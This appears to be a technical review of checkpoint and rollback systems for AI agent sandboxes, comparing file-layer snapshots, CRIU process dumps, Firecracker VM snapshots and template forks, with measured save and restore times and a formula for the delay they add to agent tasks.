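DeltaFS took 0.07 milliseconds to save files and 0.19 milliseconds to restore them. A more conventional setup based on rsync, a file-copying tool, took 143.4 and 334 milliseconds. But the difference between DeltaFS and ZFS matters little to an agent that saves once per turn, because even a 22-millisecond snapshot fits easily within the time the agent spends waiting for the model. It matters more in a tree search, which restores files often. If each checkpoint also includes memory, files may account for only a small part of the delay. In two virtual-machine systems that Dong and colleagues measured, files accounted for at most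 11% of the time to save or restore a checkpoint.

DeltaFS manages only the task's repository, so DeltaBox doesn't save files elsewhere in the virtual machine. If an agent installs system packages, the engineer would have to extend DeltaFS to the folders that hold them or save them another way.

### Slower writes after a save

Layers make saving fast partly by postponing the copying. The first time a program changes an older file after a save, overlayfs normally copies the whole file to the top layer, even if only one line changes. This is a form of write amplification, which means writing more data to disk than the program changed. Zhong and colleagues point out that renaming an older file also makes overlayfs copy it in full, so moving a large dataset can take a long time.

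In their first test of how much reflinks help, Dong and colleagues overwrote 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) in files of up to 1 MiB. On ext4, and on XFS without reflinks, the amount of data written grew with file size. With reflinks it stayed constant, because the system copied only the changed blocks.

They then replayed real edits from coding agents and measured everything that reached the disk, including the file system's own records:

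| Size of edited file | ext4 | XFS with reflinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 KiB | 136 KiB per edit | 27 KiB per edit |
| 128–256 KiB | 320.5 KiB per edit | 174 KiB per edit |

Most of the saving for small files came from XFS, which writes less bookkeeping data than ext4, while the saving for large files came mainly from reflinks. An engineer whose agent edits small source files could therefore get much of the benefit by using XFS without installing DeltaFS. Even then, each edit to a small file wrote at least three times the file's size.

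### Long chains of layers

When a program opens an old file, overlayfs may have to search every layer from the top down. *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for copying live desktop environments, reports that reads of older files slowed as layers accumulated, in tests with up to 50 layers. It concludes that overlayfs is a poor fit for desktop agents that read a lot and take frequent snapshots.

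DeltaFS has the same weakness, since it also searches the layers in order. This hardly mattered in Dong and colleagues' tree searches, because DeltaFS adds a layer only when files have changed, and no stack had more than 15 layers. An agent that works for hundreds of turns without branching could build a much taller stack.

Standard overlayfs may stop working before it becomes too slow to use. Zhong and colleagues could not create more than about 50 snapshots with it because the list of layers became too long for the mount command. DeltaFS passes the list to the kernel differently, and its stacks remained valid up to overlayfs's limit of 500 layers.

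YoloFS avoids tall stacks by keeping one current map of where each file's contents are, and a log from which it can rebuild earlier maps. Ordinary reads use only the current map, so they didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated. In a test based on Linux kernel development, YoloFS ran at about the speed of plain ext4, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. Overlayfs took 18% longer than YoloFS, partly because it had to remount for every snapshot.

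A file system that saves snapshots quickly can still be slow at other work. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which creates a new branch of the files in less than 0.35 milliseconds, regardless of project size. It runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so users don't need administrator rights. But Zhong and colleagues found that it wrote data at least 84% more slowly than ext4 and added over two minutes to a 20-second software build. An agent that compiles code often would lose far more time on builds than it could save on snapshots. The time for a whole task, including builds and tests, is therefore a better basis for choosing a method than snapshot speed alone.

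### Deleted files that stay on the disk

With snapshots or layers, deleting a file doesn't free its space if an earlier checkpoint still contains it. If an agent downloads a 5 GB dataset, takes a checkpoint and then deletes the dataset, the data still takes up 5 GB on disk. An agent that repeats this with new data can run out of disk space even though it sees few files in its project folder.

The harness can free space by deleting old checkpoints, but only if no other checkpoint uses the same data. In an overlay, it can't simply remove a layer from the middle of a stack, because later checkpoints may depend on files in that layer.

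If an agent saves a password or access key in a file, any checkpoint of that file still contains it after the file is deleted. Anyone who can read or restore the checkpoint can recover the password or key. The operator has to delete every such checkpoint, or replace the credential so that the old one no longer works.

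## Saving and restoring running programs and virtual machines

File snapshots can't restore running programs such as the web shop's server. A system can save these by writing the individual processes to disk or by saving the whole virtual machine they run in. The fastest method is to keep a frozen duplicate of a process in memory and copy it for each restore, which takes about 2 milliseconds but only works for processes that meet certain conditions.

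### Writing processes to disk with CRIU

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running processes to files and recreates them later. PLANARIAN relies on it to save running programs, and DeltaBox uses it as a fallback. According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, a page of the project's documentation, a save, or dump, works like this:

1. CRIU starts from one process, finds all its threads and descendants, and freezes them.
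2. It reads what the kernel knows about each process, including its open files, memory areas and processor registers.
3. It inserts a small piece of code into each process, because some data, such as the contents of memory, can only be written out from inside.
4. The inserted code passes the memory contents to CRIU, which writes them to image files.
5. CRIU removes the inserted code and lets go of the processes.

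By default, CRIU ends the processes it dumps, so a harness must tell it to leave them running if the agent is to continue. CRIU saves memory in pages, the units Linux uses to manage memory, usually 4,096 bytes each. CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* explains that a dump skips pages that are still identical to a file on disk, such as unmodified program code. This makes the images smaller, but the same file must be present for the restore.

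To restore a program, CRIU turns itself into the saved processes. It forks repeatedly to rebuild the process tree, opens the files and fills the memory. It then has to remove its own code from memory, so it jumps to a small piece of code at an address that neither CRIU nor the saved program uses. That code clears out CRIU's memory, moves the program's memory into place, and restores the threads, timers and permissions. CRIU leaves the timers until this last stage so that they don't go off too early.

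CRIU reopens files by their paths, so the system has to restore the file snapshot before CRIU restores the processes. Guo and colleagues freeze the whole container before CRIU starts saving them and release it only after the file snapshot is complete, so nothing can change between the two saves.

### Saving the whole virtual machine

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own operating system, called the guest, on virtual hardware provided by a program on the host. Firecracker is one such program. It runs small VMs called microVMs, and E2B builds its sandboxes on it. A Firecracker snapshot has four steps:

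1. The operator pauses the guest and its virtual processors.
2. Firecracker writes the guest's memory to one file and the state of its processors and virtual devices to another.
3. The operator copies the disk, which Firecracker doesn't do.
4. The guest resumes once the disk copy is complete, so that disk and memory match.

When Firecracker takes a snapshot, it doesn't force the guest's latest disk writes onto the host's physical storage, so a power failure soon afterward could leave the snapshot with an incomplete disk.

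To restore a snapshot, the operator loads its files into a new Firecracker process, and the guest continues from the saved state. The snapshot includes the guest's operating system, so Firecracker doesn't have to collect the details of each process. But a full snapshot copies all of the guest's memory, including parts unrelated to the agent.

### Forking from a frozen template

Linux's fork operation duplicates a single process rather than a whole environment. It copies only the process's page tables, which record where each page is in physical memory, and the two processes then share the pages by copy-on-write. Copying the tables takes far less time than copying the memory.

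DeltaCR, the part of DeltaBox that saves process state, uses fork in this way:

1. When the agent has finished an action, its process forks.
2. DeltaCR freezes the new copy, which becomes the template for this checkpoint. The original process continues.
3. In the background, CRIU writes an incremental dump to disk in case the template is lost.
4. To restore, DeltaCR ends the current process and forks the template. The copy continues from the point of the save, and the template stays available for later restores.

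Dong and colleagues measured 8.87 milliseconds for the fork during a save and 1.34 milliseconds for the fork during a restore.

A fork copies only the thread that calls it. If another thread holds a lock during the fork, the lock stays locked in the copy, with no thread to release it. The agent therefore shuts down its temporary threads before it forks. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox doesn't use a template for that checkpoint and restores from the CRIU dump instead. In the web shop, the running web server could count as a child process, so the agent would lose the fastest kind of restore when it has a running program to save.

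Connections to the model need separate treatment because the libraries that manage them keep connections open and run background threads. DeltaBox moves these libraries into a proxy, a separate process that it doesn't fork or dump. The agent exchanges short messages with the proxy through a pipe. If the model's reply arrives during a save, the proxy holds it until the agent is ready. After a restore, the new copy of the agent inherits the same pipe and doesn't have to reconnect.

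### Saving only the pages that changed

For an incremental dump, CRIU asks the kernel which pages a process has written to since the last dump. Emelyanov (2013), in *Soft-Dirty PTEs*, describes how the kernel keeps track:

1. CRIU tells the kernel to clear a mark, called the soft-dirty bit, on each of the process's pages. The kernel also makes the pages read-only.
2. When the program first writes to one of these pages, the processor interrupts it, which is called a page fault. The kernel sets the mark, makes the page writable again, and lets the program continue.
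3. At the next save, CRIU reads the marks and dumps only the marked pages.

Each fault is short because the page is already in memory and the kernel only has to change its page table entry. Later writes to the same page cause no faults until the next save. The kernel tracks changes by whole page, so changing one byte adds 4,096 bytes to the dump.

The same marks can shorten the time a large program is frozen. CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* describes a "pre-dump", which copies the memory first and freezes the program for as little time as possible. A normal dump then saves only the pages that have changed since. A pre-dump can't be restored by itself because it leaves out open files and other state.

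Firecracker also offers incremental saves, called diff snapshots. The operator has to enable tracking of changed pages, which uses some processor time, and enable it again each time a snapshot is loaded. To restore a diff snapshot, the operator first has to copy its pages over those of an earlier full snapshot. If there are several diffs, the operator has to apply them in order.

Dong and colleagues found that CRIU restores took longer as the chain of incremental dumps grew, so DeltaBox merges older dumps in the background. PLANARIAN instead makes a new full dump after a set number of incremental ones. Both systems must keep an old dump on disk as long as a later one depends on it.

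Incremental saving also leaves much of the fixed work, because CRIU still has to freeze the processes, collect their details and insert its code. Dong and colleagues say an incremental CRIU dump takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so DeltaBox doesn't make the agent wait for it.

### The full dump after every restore

CRIU can save incrementally, but its first dump after a restore is always a full one, even if the program has changed almost nothing. This limitation matters particularly for agents, and Guo and colleagues trace it to two causes.

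A restored process gets new memory areas and page tables. The kernel marks every new memory area as changed, because a program might have replaced an old area with a new one at the same address. Therefore, all the restored pages look as if the program has just written to them.

CRIU also makes an incremental dump only if the process started before the previous dump, because Linux reuses process numbers. If process 50 ended after a dump and a new process got its number, an incremental dump would save only the new process's recent changes. A restore would then combine those changes with the old process's memory and produce a corrupted program. A restored process fails this check because it started after the previous dump, so CRIU does not make an incremental dump of it.

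PLANARIAN gets around both problems without modifying CRIU or the kernel. CRIU can run a script after it has rebuilt the processes but before they start running. PLANARIAN uses this moment as follows:

1. It clears the marks on all the restored pages. This is safe because their contents have just come from the dump, so nothing has changed yet.
2. It finds the latest start time of any restored thread and waits until the system clock has moved at least one tick past it. Call this time E.
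3. After the restore, it changes the recorded creation time of the old dump to E. The restored processes now appear older than the dump and pass the check, while any process that starts later still fails it.

When PLANARIAN forks an environment, it makes these changes to a separate copy of the dump, because two sandboxes might otherwise write to the same files.

In a test with an artificial program that filled 8 GB of memory, the first save after a rollback was 11 times faster with PLANARIAN than with CRIU's ordinary incremental dumps. The gain applies only to the first save after a restore, when ordinary CRIU has to make a full dump. In a tree search, nearly every save is the first one after a restore, so ordinary CRIU would rarely make an incremental dump. The extra full dump would matter little in a system that restores only after a rare crash.

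In the same series of tests, PLANARIAN's incremental save was 74 times faster than a full export of the container, but its rollback was only 4 times faster. The rollback still had to rebuild a process with 8 GB of memory.

### Loading memory on demand

A restored program can start before all its memory is loaded. CRIU's *lazy pages* describes a helper process that the kernel notifies when the program tries to use a missing page. The helper then fills in that page. If the program doesn't try to use any missing pages for a while, the helper copies the remaining ones in the background. *Lazy Process Migration*, a set of slides on moving processes between machines, gives an example in which a 200 MB process needs only 116 KB before it can run.

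Firecracker also loads guest memory on demand, mapping it to the snapshot file and reading each page when the guest first uses it. Firecracker keeps the guest's changes out of the file, so several VMs can share it. The operator has to keep the file unchanged while any of them is running, because editing it would corrupt their memory.

Restarting a program before all its memory is loaded moves much of the delay to after the restore, when the program has to stop for missing pages. *FaaSnap* (Ao, Porter and Voelker, 2022) studied VM snapshots for cloud functions, short programs that a provider starts on request. It found that a page fault takes much longer if the host has to read the page from disk than if the page is already in the host's memory. A system could preload the pages that the program used last time, but *FaaSnap* also found that the pages a function needs can change dramatically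 with its input. An agent may be even harder to predict, since it often goes back to a checkpoint to do something different.

Dong and colleagues' measurements include this delay. Waiting for the agent to respond after the VM had resumed accounted for 61% of the restore time in E2B and 54% in CubeSandbox, an open-source sandbox system from Tencent. Loading pages was probably only part of this wait, because the software inside the VM also had to become ready. The time until the sandbox completes its first command is therefore a better basis for comparing systems, since a measurement that stops when the VM resumes could miss more than half the wait.

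Template forks postpone some work too, because the kernel copies each shared page only when it is first written to. DeltaBox can copy all the pages early in the background, but this increased its memory use more than fivefold. Copying early also marked every page as changed, so the next incremental dump became a full one. Dong and colleagues leave this option off by default because the page faults it avoids are short compared with model calls and tool runs.

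### Measured times for one save and one restore

Dong and colleagues compared six setups by replaying saves and restores from tree searches on SWE-bench. Every setup had to bring back both the files and the running programs. The times are averages per event.

| Setup | How it recovers running programs | Save | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Repeats the agent's earlier commands | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
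| Firecracker with a separate disk snapshot | Whole VM, changed memory only | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Process dump, changed memory only | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Whole VM, changed memory only | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Whole VM, changed memory only | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Fork from a template | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox after evicting the template | CRIU dump, loaded on demand | 10.83 ms | 9.29 ms |

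Replay saves quickly because it copies the original project only once per search. Its restores took from 10.6 seconds for small projects to 19.9 seconds for SymPy, a mathematics library. The plain Firecracker setup restored slowly because it had to merge a chain of diff snapshots each time. CubeSandbox spent 84% of its save time on the memory snapshot.

In a separate breakdown of the CRIU setup, CRIU itself took 349 milliseconds of a save and 103 milliseconds of a restore. DeltaBox's fallback also uses CRIU, but the CRIU part of its restore took only 8.72 milliseconds. One likely reason is that DeltaBox keeps the model connections and their threads in the proxy, so CRIU has less to rebuild.

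DeltaBox's checkpoint time of 10.83 milliseconds doesn't include the background dump. Until that dump finishes, the process part of the checkpoint exists only as a template in memory, and a crash would lose it. The restore time of 9.29 milliseconds may be too low for old checkpoints, because DeltaBox keeps recent dumps in memory and would have to read older ones from disk if memory ran short. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox and ran all the tests themselves, on one 96-core server with a fast local disk.

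### Why E2B's documented figure is higher

E2B documents a pause time of about 4 seconds per GiB of memory, so pausing a 2 GiB sandbox would take about 8 seconds. Dong and colleagues measured 1.07 seconds.

The two figures are for different operations. E2B's is a rule of thumb for its own service, where the time grows with the sandbox's total memory. Dong and colleagues ran E2B's open-source software on their own server and used incremental snapshots. At 4 seconds per GiB, 1.07 seconds is enough to write about 270 MiB, a plausible amount for an agent's changes since the last checkpoint. This check is rough because their server's disk may have been faster or slower than E2B's.

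The documented figure is the better planning estimate for E2B's hosted service until engineers have timed their own sandboxes. The lower figure is a better guide for frequent saves on self-hosted machines. The difference can decide whether checkpoints are practical, because a typical 3-second model reply leaves enough time for a 1-second save but not an 8-second one.

### Choosing between whole machines and templates

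A VM snapshot is the safer choice when an engineer can't predict what the agent will run, because it saves the guest's operating system and every program running on it, including multithreaded ones. VMs also provide strong isolation. Each branch of a search can have its own VM, so a command that damages one VM doesn't affect the others.

DeltaBox runs all the branches of a task inside one VM. Each branch has its own processes and its own writable file layer, but they share the guest's kernel, the proxy, and all files outside the task's repository. If one branch changes a system-wide setting, the change affects the other branches, and a rollback won't undo it.

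To keep templates from filling memory, DeltaBox can limit their number and evict the least recently used one. Restoring from an evicted template took about 7 milliseconds longer in the tests, so a strict limit adds little delay as long as the dumps stay in memory.

Dong and colleagues wrote about 500 lines of code to fit DeltaBox to SWE-agent, 800 for LangGraph and 2,200 for Codex. Codex runs several threads and starts separate processes for its tools, so it depends on CRIU to save them.

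Some systems apply copy-on-write to whole VMs. Dong and colleagues describe ZeroBoot, which starts new VMs quickly from a fixed template. Updating the template requires a full snapshot, which takes about 15 seconds, so ZeroBoot is better suited to making many copies of one starting point than to checkpointing an agent every turn.

For an agent that saves once per turn and rarely rolls back, half a second per restore is acceptable, and the wider coverage of a VM snapshot matters more than faster restores. Templates suit tree search better. Restores of a few milliseconds also make checkpoints practical for small jobs. DeltaBox saves before it runs a project's tests and restores afterward, so caches and temporary files from the tests don't affect the next attempt.

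### Lost connections and wrong clocks

A restored program continues from the moment it was saved, but the computers it was connected to have kept running since then. Firecracker doesn't save network traffic in transit or guarantee that connections survive. In the web shop, the restored server could accept new visitors, but its connection to the remote database might be dead. If the server doesn't reconnect automatically, its first query fails, and the agent may mistake this for a bug in its own code.

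AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a guide to Amazon's hosted microVMs, advises developers to check connections after a restore and reopen them if necessary. Amazon's software libraries usually do this automatically. Copies of a VM can also interfere with each other. *#snapsafety*, the description of a FOSDEM conference talk, gives the example of two VMs that join a network with the same network settings.

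After a restore, the guest's clock continues from the time of the snapshot. If the checkpoint is three hours old, the clock will be three hours slow until something corrects it. New log entries will then be timestamped earlier than events that have already happened, and the program may accept a security certificate that has since expired. A template fork avoids this because the VM around it keeps running.

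### Repeated random numbers

Programs need random numbers for passwords, encryption keys and unique identifiers. They usually get these numbers from a generator, which turns a secret internal state into a long, unpredictable sequence. Two copies of a program that start from the same state can produce the same sequence. Two branches of the web shop could then create the same key for signing customers' login sessions, and anyone who learned one key would have both. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) identifies the same risk for nonces, which are numbers that an encryption method must never use twice.

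Firecracker's documentation treats running from the same saved state more than once as insecure. It gives one safe case, in which the original VM stops at the snapshot and exactly one copy continues from it. An ordinary rollback doesn't meet this condition, because the agent has already run past the checkpoint before returning to it. The problem therefore affects anyone who uses VM snapshots for rollback, even with a single agent.

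One remedy is the Virtual Machine Generation ID, which UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes as a random 128-bit number that changes whenever someone copies a VM or restores it to an earlier state. Software in the guest can check the number and, if it has changed, give its random number generator a new starting state. Linux does this for the kernel's generator, but the FOSDEM talk warns that programs with their own generators may still produce repeated values. AWS recommends generators that draw on the kernel's and provides a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It also tells developers to create keys and identifiers after a VM starts, so that the snapshot doesn't contain them.

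A process fork or a CRIU restore inside a running VM doesn't change the VM's number, so programs need another way to detect these events. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* warns that versions of this encryption library up to 3.6.5, and version 4.0.0, don't protect one of their random generators against forks. Newer versions can still miss a fork if the copy has the same process ID as the original. CRIU gives restored processes their old process IDs, so this protection may also fail after a CRIU restore.

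### Expired credentials and secrets in memory

A restored program has the access tokens it held at the checkpoint. If a token has expired since then, or the service has replaced it, the program's next request with that token will fail. The harness can fetch a new token after each restore, or keep credentials in a process it doesn't roll back, such as a proxy, so they stay current.

Memory snapshots can contain passwords and keys that the program never wrote to a file, so operators have to protect the snapshots as carefully as the credentials themselves. Firecracker checks only one of the snapshot files it loads for accidental damage, wouldn't detect deliberate tampering with any of them, and leaves encryption and authentication to the operator. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* presents an interface called MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND that lets a program mark memory for the system to erase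 when the VM is suspended. The program then has to obtain any erased secrets again after a restore.

The order of these repairs matters. The harness should correct the clock before checking whether credentials have expired, and reset the random-number generators before opening encrypted connections, which depend on them. It can then replace old tokens, reconnect to outside services, and send the agent's next command.

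## Working out the time added to each task

Published tests of checkpointing for agents report anything from no measurable delay to tasks that take almost four times as long. The speed of a single save or restore explains only part of this range. How often the agent has to stop and wait for one matters at least as much. One formula covers both:

T_added = Σ max(0, s_i − w_i) + Σ r_j + D

- s_i is the time from the moment checkpoint i could start until it is complete, including any time in a queue.
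- w_i is the model wait available to hide that checkpoint.
- r_j is the time for restore j, up to the point where the restored sandbox completes its first command.
- D is the slowdown of normal running, meaning the extra time tools need between saves. For example, the first write to a memory page or an old file takes longer after a save.

The formula leaves out work that the agent has to repeat after a restore, which depends on how often the system saves.

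An engineer has to apply the first term to each checkpoint separately, because a long wait in one turn can't make up for a short wait in another. Suppose the web shop agent makes four saves:

| When the system saves | Model wait | Time to save | Exposed delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a template edit | 3.1 s | 0.05 s | 0 s |
| After the web server starts | 2.0 s | 0.9 s | 0 s |
| Between two commands in the same turn | 0 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
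| Before a very short model reply | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |

Saving delays the agent by 1.3 seconds. A calculation from averages would predict no delay, because the average save takes 0.7 seconds and the average wait is 1.4 seconds. If the agent also restores once, in 0.6 seconds, and its tools lose another 0.1 seconds, checkpointing adds 2.0 seconds to the task.

### Fitting a save into the model wait

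Crab schedules each save around the model call like this:

1. The harness sends its request. Crab's proxy forwards it at once, so the model starts work without delay.
2. The inspector checks what the last turn changed. With the agent inside the sandbox, this took a median of 54 to 72 milliseconds.
3. If the turn changed something, the save joins a normal queue.
4. If the model replies before the save is complete, the proxy holds the reply and moves the save to a high-priority queue. Crab's workers always take jobs from this queue first.
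5. When the save is complete, the proxy releases the reply, and the agent runs the next tool.

The exposed delay is the time a reply spends in the proxy in step 4. The proxy's own work took at most 40 microseconds in 95% of turns, too little to matter.

The two queues help when many sandboxes share a host, because a save can wait without adding delay while its model call is still running. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 sandboxes on one host and model waits shortened to 20–60% of their real length. The priority queue reduced the median exposed delay by up to 41.6% and the 95th percentile by up to 31.3%, compared with serving saves in order of arrival.

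A scheduler can also skip saves that are slow or unlikely to be needed. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) packs many sandboxes onto one host. If the host becomes overloaded, TideSand stops some of the running tool calls, rolls their sandboxes back, and runs the calls again later. To allow this, it saves a sandbox when the agent sends its model request, but only if the host is busy, the next tool call is likely to need a lot of processor time, and the save should take only a small fraction of the time a typical call takes. In the tests, it saved before fewer than 3% of tool calls and rolled back fewer than 0.5%. Frozen time and discarded work accounted for less than 2% of processor time.

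### When the wait is too short

A faster model leaves less time to save a checkpoint while the agent waits for a reply. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, the median model reply took 3.7 seconds for SWE-agent, 3.1 for Claude Code and 1.8 for iFlow-cli. Saving the running programs takes 0.7 to 1 second, so it would finish within all three waits. If the model were five times as fast, Claude Code's median wait would be about 0.6 seconds, and a one-second save would delay the agent by 0.4 seconds. The overhead would also be a larger percentage of the task's time, because the task would be shorter.

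**Several tool calls in a row.** In Guo and colleagues' 50 database tasks, the harness sometimes sent several requests without waiting for the model between them, and PLANARIAN saved after each one. Tasks took 3% longer, partly because of these saves and partly because of the rollbacks and extra database work. The harness could instead save once after the whole batch, but then the agent couldn't return to a point in the middle.

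Some programs hold so much data in memory that saving it takes longer than any ordinary model wait. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that arranges components on a chip with Innovus, a commercial design tool. For a session that used 5.0 GB of memory, Innovus took 11.4 seconds to save its state to disk and 75.1 seconds to start a second copy from that save. If the save overlapped with a model wait of 3.1 seconds, it would add 8.3 seconds to the task and the load would add 75.1, for a total of 83.4 seconds. For a session of 8.8 GB, saving and loading took 185.7 seconds.

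TimeTravelContainer avoids the disk by forking the whole running container in memory with copy-on-write. A fork took 1.0 seconds for the smaller session and 3.0 seconds for the larger one.

### Crowded hosts

A save that takes under a second on a quiet machine can take many times longer when other sandboxes are saving too. Wu and colleagues started 64 process dumps at once on a cloud server with fast local disks:

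| Memory per process | Time for 64 simultaneous dumps |
| --- | --- |
| 128 MB | 7.8 s |
| 256 MB | 12.7 s |
| 512 MB | 23.8 s |
| 1 GB | 47.4 s |

If a save runs during a 3.1-second wait for the model, only the time beyond 3.1 seconds delays the agent. A 7.8-second save therefore adds 4.7 seconds, and a 47.4-second save adds 44.3 seconds, many times the length of a normal turn.

These times imply that the server wrote between 1.0 and 1.4 GB per second in total, whatever the size of each dump. An engineer can therefore estimate how long a burst of saves will take by dividing the total data by the host's write speed during dumps. That speed can be well below the disk's advertised speed, so the engineer needs to measure it.

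A busy host can overload its disks even without 64 saves starting at the same instant, which rarely happens. With 100 sandboxes that each save every turn, the recordings produced a median of 17 saves per second. The paper cites a typical baseline of 185 MB of memory for an agent's software. If every save wrote that much, the host would have to write about 3.1 GB per second, more than twice the rate it reached in the dump test. Each agent waits for its own save before it continues, so all the agents would slow down until they produced saves no faster than the disks could write them.

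The task times for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench show this happening. Every run except the fault-free one included one crash.

| Sandboxes on the host | No crash, no checkpoints | Crab | Everything saved every turn | Restart from the beginning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 107 s | 108 s | 107 s | 160 s |
| 32 | 106 s | 108 s | 146 s | 166 s |
| 64 | 111 s | 111 s | 340 s | 169 s |
| 96 | 126 s | 127 s | 476 s | 201 s |

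With 16 sandboxes on the host, saving everything every turn added no measurable time, so a test at low load would have missed the slowdown at higher loads. With 64, tasks took 3.06 times as long as without checkpoints, and with 96 they took 3.78 times as long. At that point, making no checkpoints and starting again after the crash would have been faster.

Crab avoided the problem by skipping most saves. The added time also depends on what kind of state changes. SWE-agent's turns changed almost only files, so even saving every turn added less than 1% to task time with 96 sandboxes.

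In runs of Crab without crashes, at least half the tasks had no exposed delay, however many sandboxes the server ran. But the 95th percentile rose from 0.44% of task time with 64 sandboxes to 3.65% with 96, which is about 4.6 seconds for a 126-second task. This jump suggests that the server was close to its limit, which an operator who plans capacity from the median would miss.

Crowding can also change an agent's results. If the web shop agent times how fast a page loads while other sandboxes are saving, it may blame its own edit for a delay caused by a slow disk. Li and colleagues measured a related effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. They scored the same finished programs on a host with reserved resources and on an overbooked one. Overbooking changed the scores by an average of 77%, raising some and lowering others. General competition for the processor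 and memory caused the changes, not checkpoints in particular, but heavy saving competes for some of the same resources.

Delaying a tool call is better than running it on an overloaded host. A late reply looks the same to the agent as a slow model, and it doesn't affect the agent's measurements. The exception is a task with a time limit, where any delay uses up some of the allowed time.

### Measured effects on whole tasks

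The main end-to-end tests compare a system designed for agents with one that takes full or whole-machine snapshots. Percentages show the added time relative to the length of a run without checkpoints. For DeltaBox, they are relative to the time spent on model calls and tools.

| Test | Type of run | System designed for agents | Full or whole-machine snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crab, 100 Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Code | Straight through, one crash | Up to 1.9% | 206% at 64 sandboxes, 278% at 96 |
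| PLANARIAN, 9 Terminal-Bench tasks | Straight through, one rollback | 1% | 20% |
| PLANARIAN, 16 DevOps-Gym tasks | Straight through, with rollback | Under 3% | 59% |
| DeltaBox, 12 SWE-bench searches | Tree search | 1–2% | 64–104% |

In the Terminal-Bench test, PLANARIAN and its comparison system both saved after every tool call. On DevOps-Gym, a benchmark of software build and operations tasks, full snapshots and rollbacks took about 24 times as long as PLANARIAN's, too long to finish while the model was running.

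The right-hand column covers more than one way of making full snapshots, and the overhead depends on the method. Saving everything every turn added no time in Crab's test with 16 sandboxes, which used fast ZFS snapshots and saved memory incrementally where possible. Full snapshots added 20% and 59% in PLANARIAN's tests, which made them with Podman's standard export. That export writes out all the processes and file changes each time.

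Moving a task between machines adds little time if the provider gives some warning. In another test of Crab, each sandbox received 60 seconds' notice before it lost its machine. Saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds, even though 96 sandboxes shared a much slower network disk. One to five moves per task added 0.45% to 3.01% to the median task time.

### Why the same operations delay a search more

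An average search in DeltaBox's tests had 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores. At the speeds that Dong and colleagues measured for self-hosted E2B, and with none of the time hidden, the formula gives:

26.4 × 1.072 s + 27.8 × 0.425 s = 28.3 s + 11.8 s ≈ 40 s

The measurements support the assumption that none of this time was hidden. Saves make up 71% of the total, the same share the paper reports for E2B. The same calculation for CubeSandbox also gives about 40 seconds, with 55% from saves, which again matches the paper. Each save paused the whole virtual machine, including the agent.

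With E2B, saving and restoring took 40 seconds, or 41.5% of the running time, which implies that the model and tools together needed less than a minute. The model was fairly small and ran on local GPUs. If its replies had been slower, the same 40 seconds would have been a smaller share.

Another task might run straight through, with 26 saves at the same speed and one restore. If the harness runs outside the virtual machine, it can keep waiting for the model's response while the machine is paused. Each 1.07-second save then fits into a typical 3.1-second wait, so only the restore adds time. The added time falls from 40 seconds to about 0.4 seconds, even though saves and restores run at the same speed as before.

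At the slower speeds E2B documents for its hosted service, the search would take an extra four minutes with 2 GiB of memory, and each save in the straight task would add about 5 seconds of waiting.

Some searches lose less time than this. Guo and colleagues ran tree searches on nine Terminal-Bench tasks and found that the search took only 9% longer with full snapshots than with PLANARIAN, although the snapshots themselves took ten times as long. The search called the model twice at each step, which left more time for the snapshot work to overlap with model calls. The harness could also fork a sandbox during a model call, whereas DeltaBox's searches had to finish each restore before the next round could begin. When a fork can overlap with a model call, an engineer can replace r_j in the formula with max(0, r_j − w_j).

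Part of DeltaBox's advantage therefore comes from scheduling. If all of E2B's saves had finished while the agent was waiting for the model, E2B would have added about 12 seconds instead of 40. The rest comes from DeltaBox's faster restores, which take 1.86 milliseconds each and add only 0.05 seconds over a whole search.

This is less than the 1–2% that DeltaBox added in practice, which would be up to about a second. The rest probably comes mostly from D, such as copying shared memory pages after each restore.

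### When a fork shortens the task

The added time can be negative if a fork replaces slower work. In a second test of TimeTravelContainer, an agent repaired errors in chip layouts and checked each candidate repair with the program KLayout. Normally the harness starts KLayout afresh for every check. Guo, Zhang and colleagues started it once and forked the prepared session instead. Over ten rounds, forking made the work about twice as fast for seven small layouts and 8 to 9.7 times as fast for three larger ones. The time for the largest job fell from 23.7 to 2.5 hours.

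How much this matters depends on how long each branch runs afterwards. Saving and reloading the smaller Innovus session took 86.5 seconds. If each branch then runs for ten minutes, saving and reloading adds 14% to that time, while a one-second fork adds 0.2%. If each branch runs for only 20 seconds, they add 433% and 5%. The chip-placement agent is closer to the ten-minute case, because the design tool spends minutes routing wires in each attempt.

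Wu and colleagues used forks to start work before the main model had replied. A fast draft model predicted the next action, and Crab ran it in a forked sandbox. Crab kept the result if the main model chose the same action and discarded the fork otherwise. When about half the predictions were right, the median time for a SWE-bench task fell from 224 to 206 seconds. The draft model was simulated, so a real one might be right more or less often.

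### Limits of the published measurements

The researchers who built each system also tested it, and they chose and set up the systems they compared it with. The results aren't necessarily wrong, but the comparisons probably make the new systems look better than an independent test would. Comparing PLANARIAN with Podman's export is one example. The samples are also small, so one unusual task could noticeably change an average over nine.

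Nearly all the task times come from replays of recorded runs. Replay rules out differences in time caused by the model choosing different actions, but it can't show how a live agent would respond to the checkpoints. If a save breaks a network connection, a live agent may spend several turns investigating, and a replay would miss that time because it only repeats the recorded actions.

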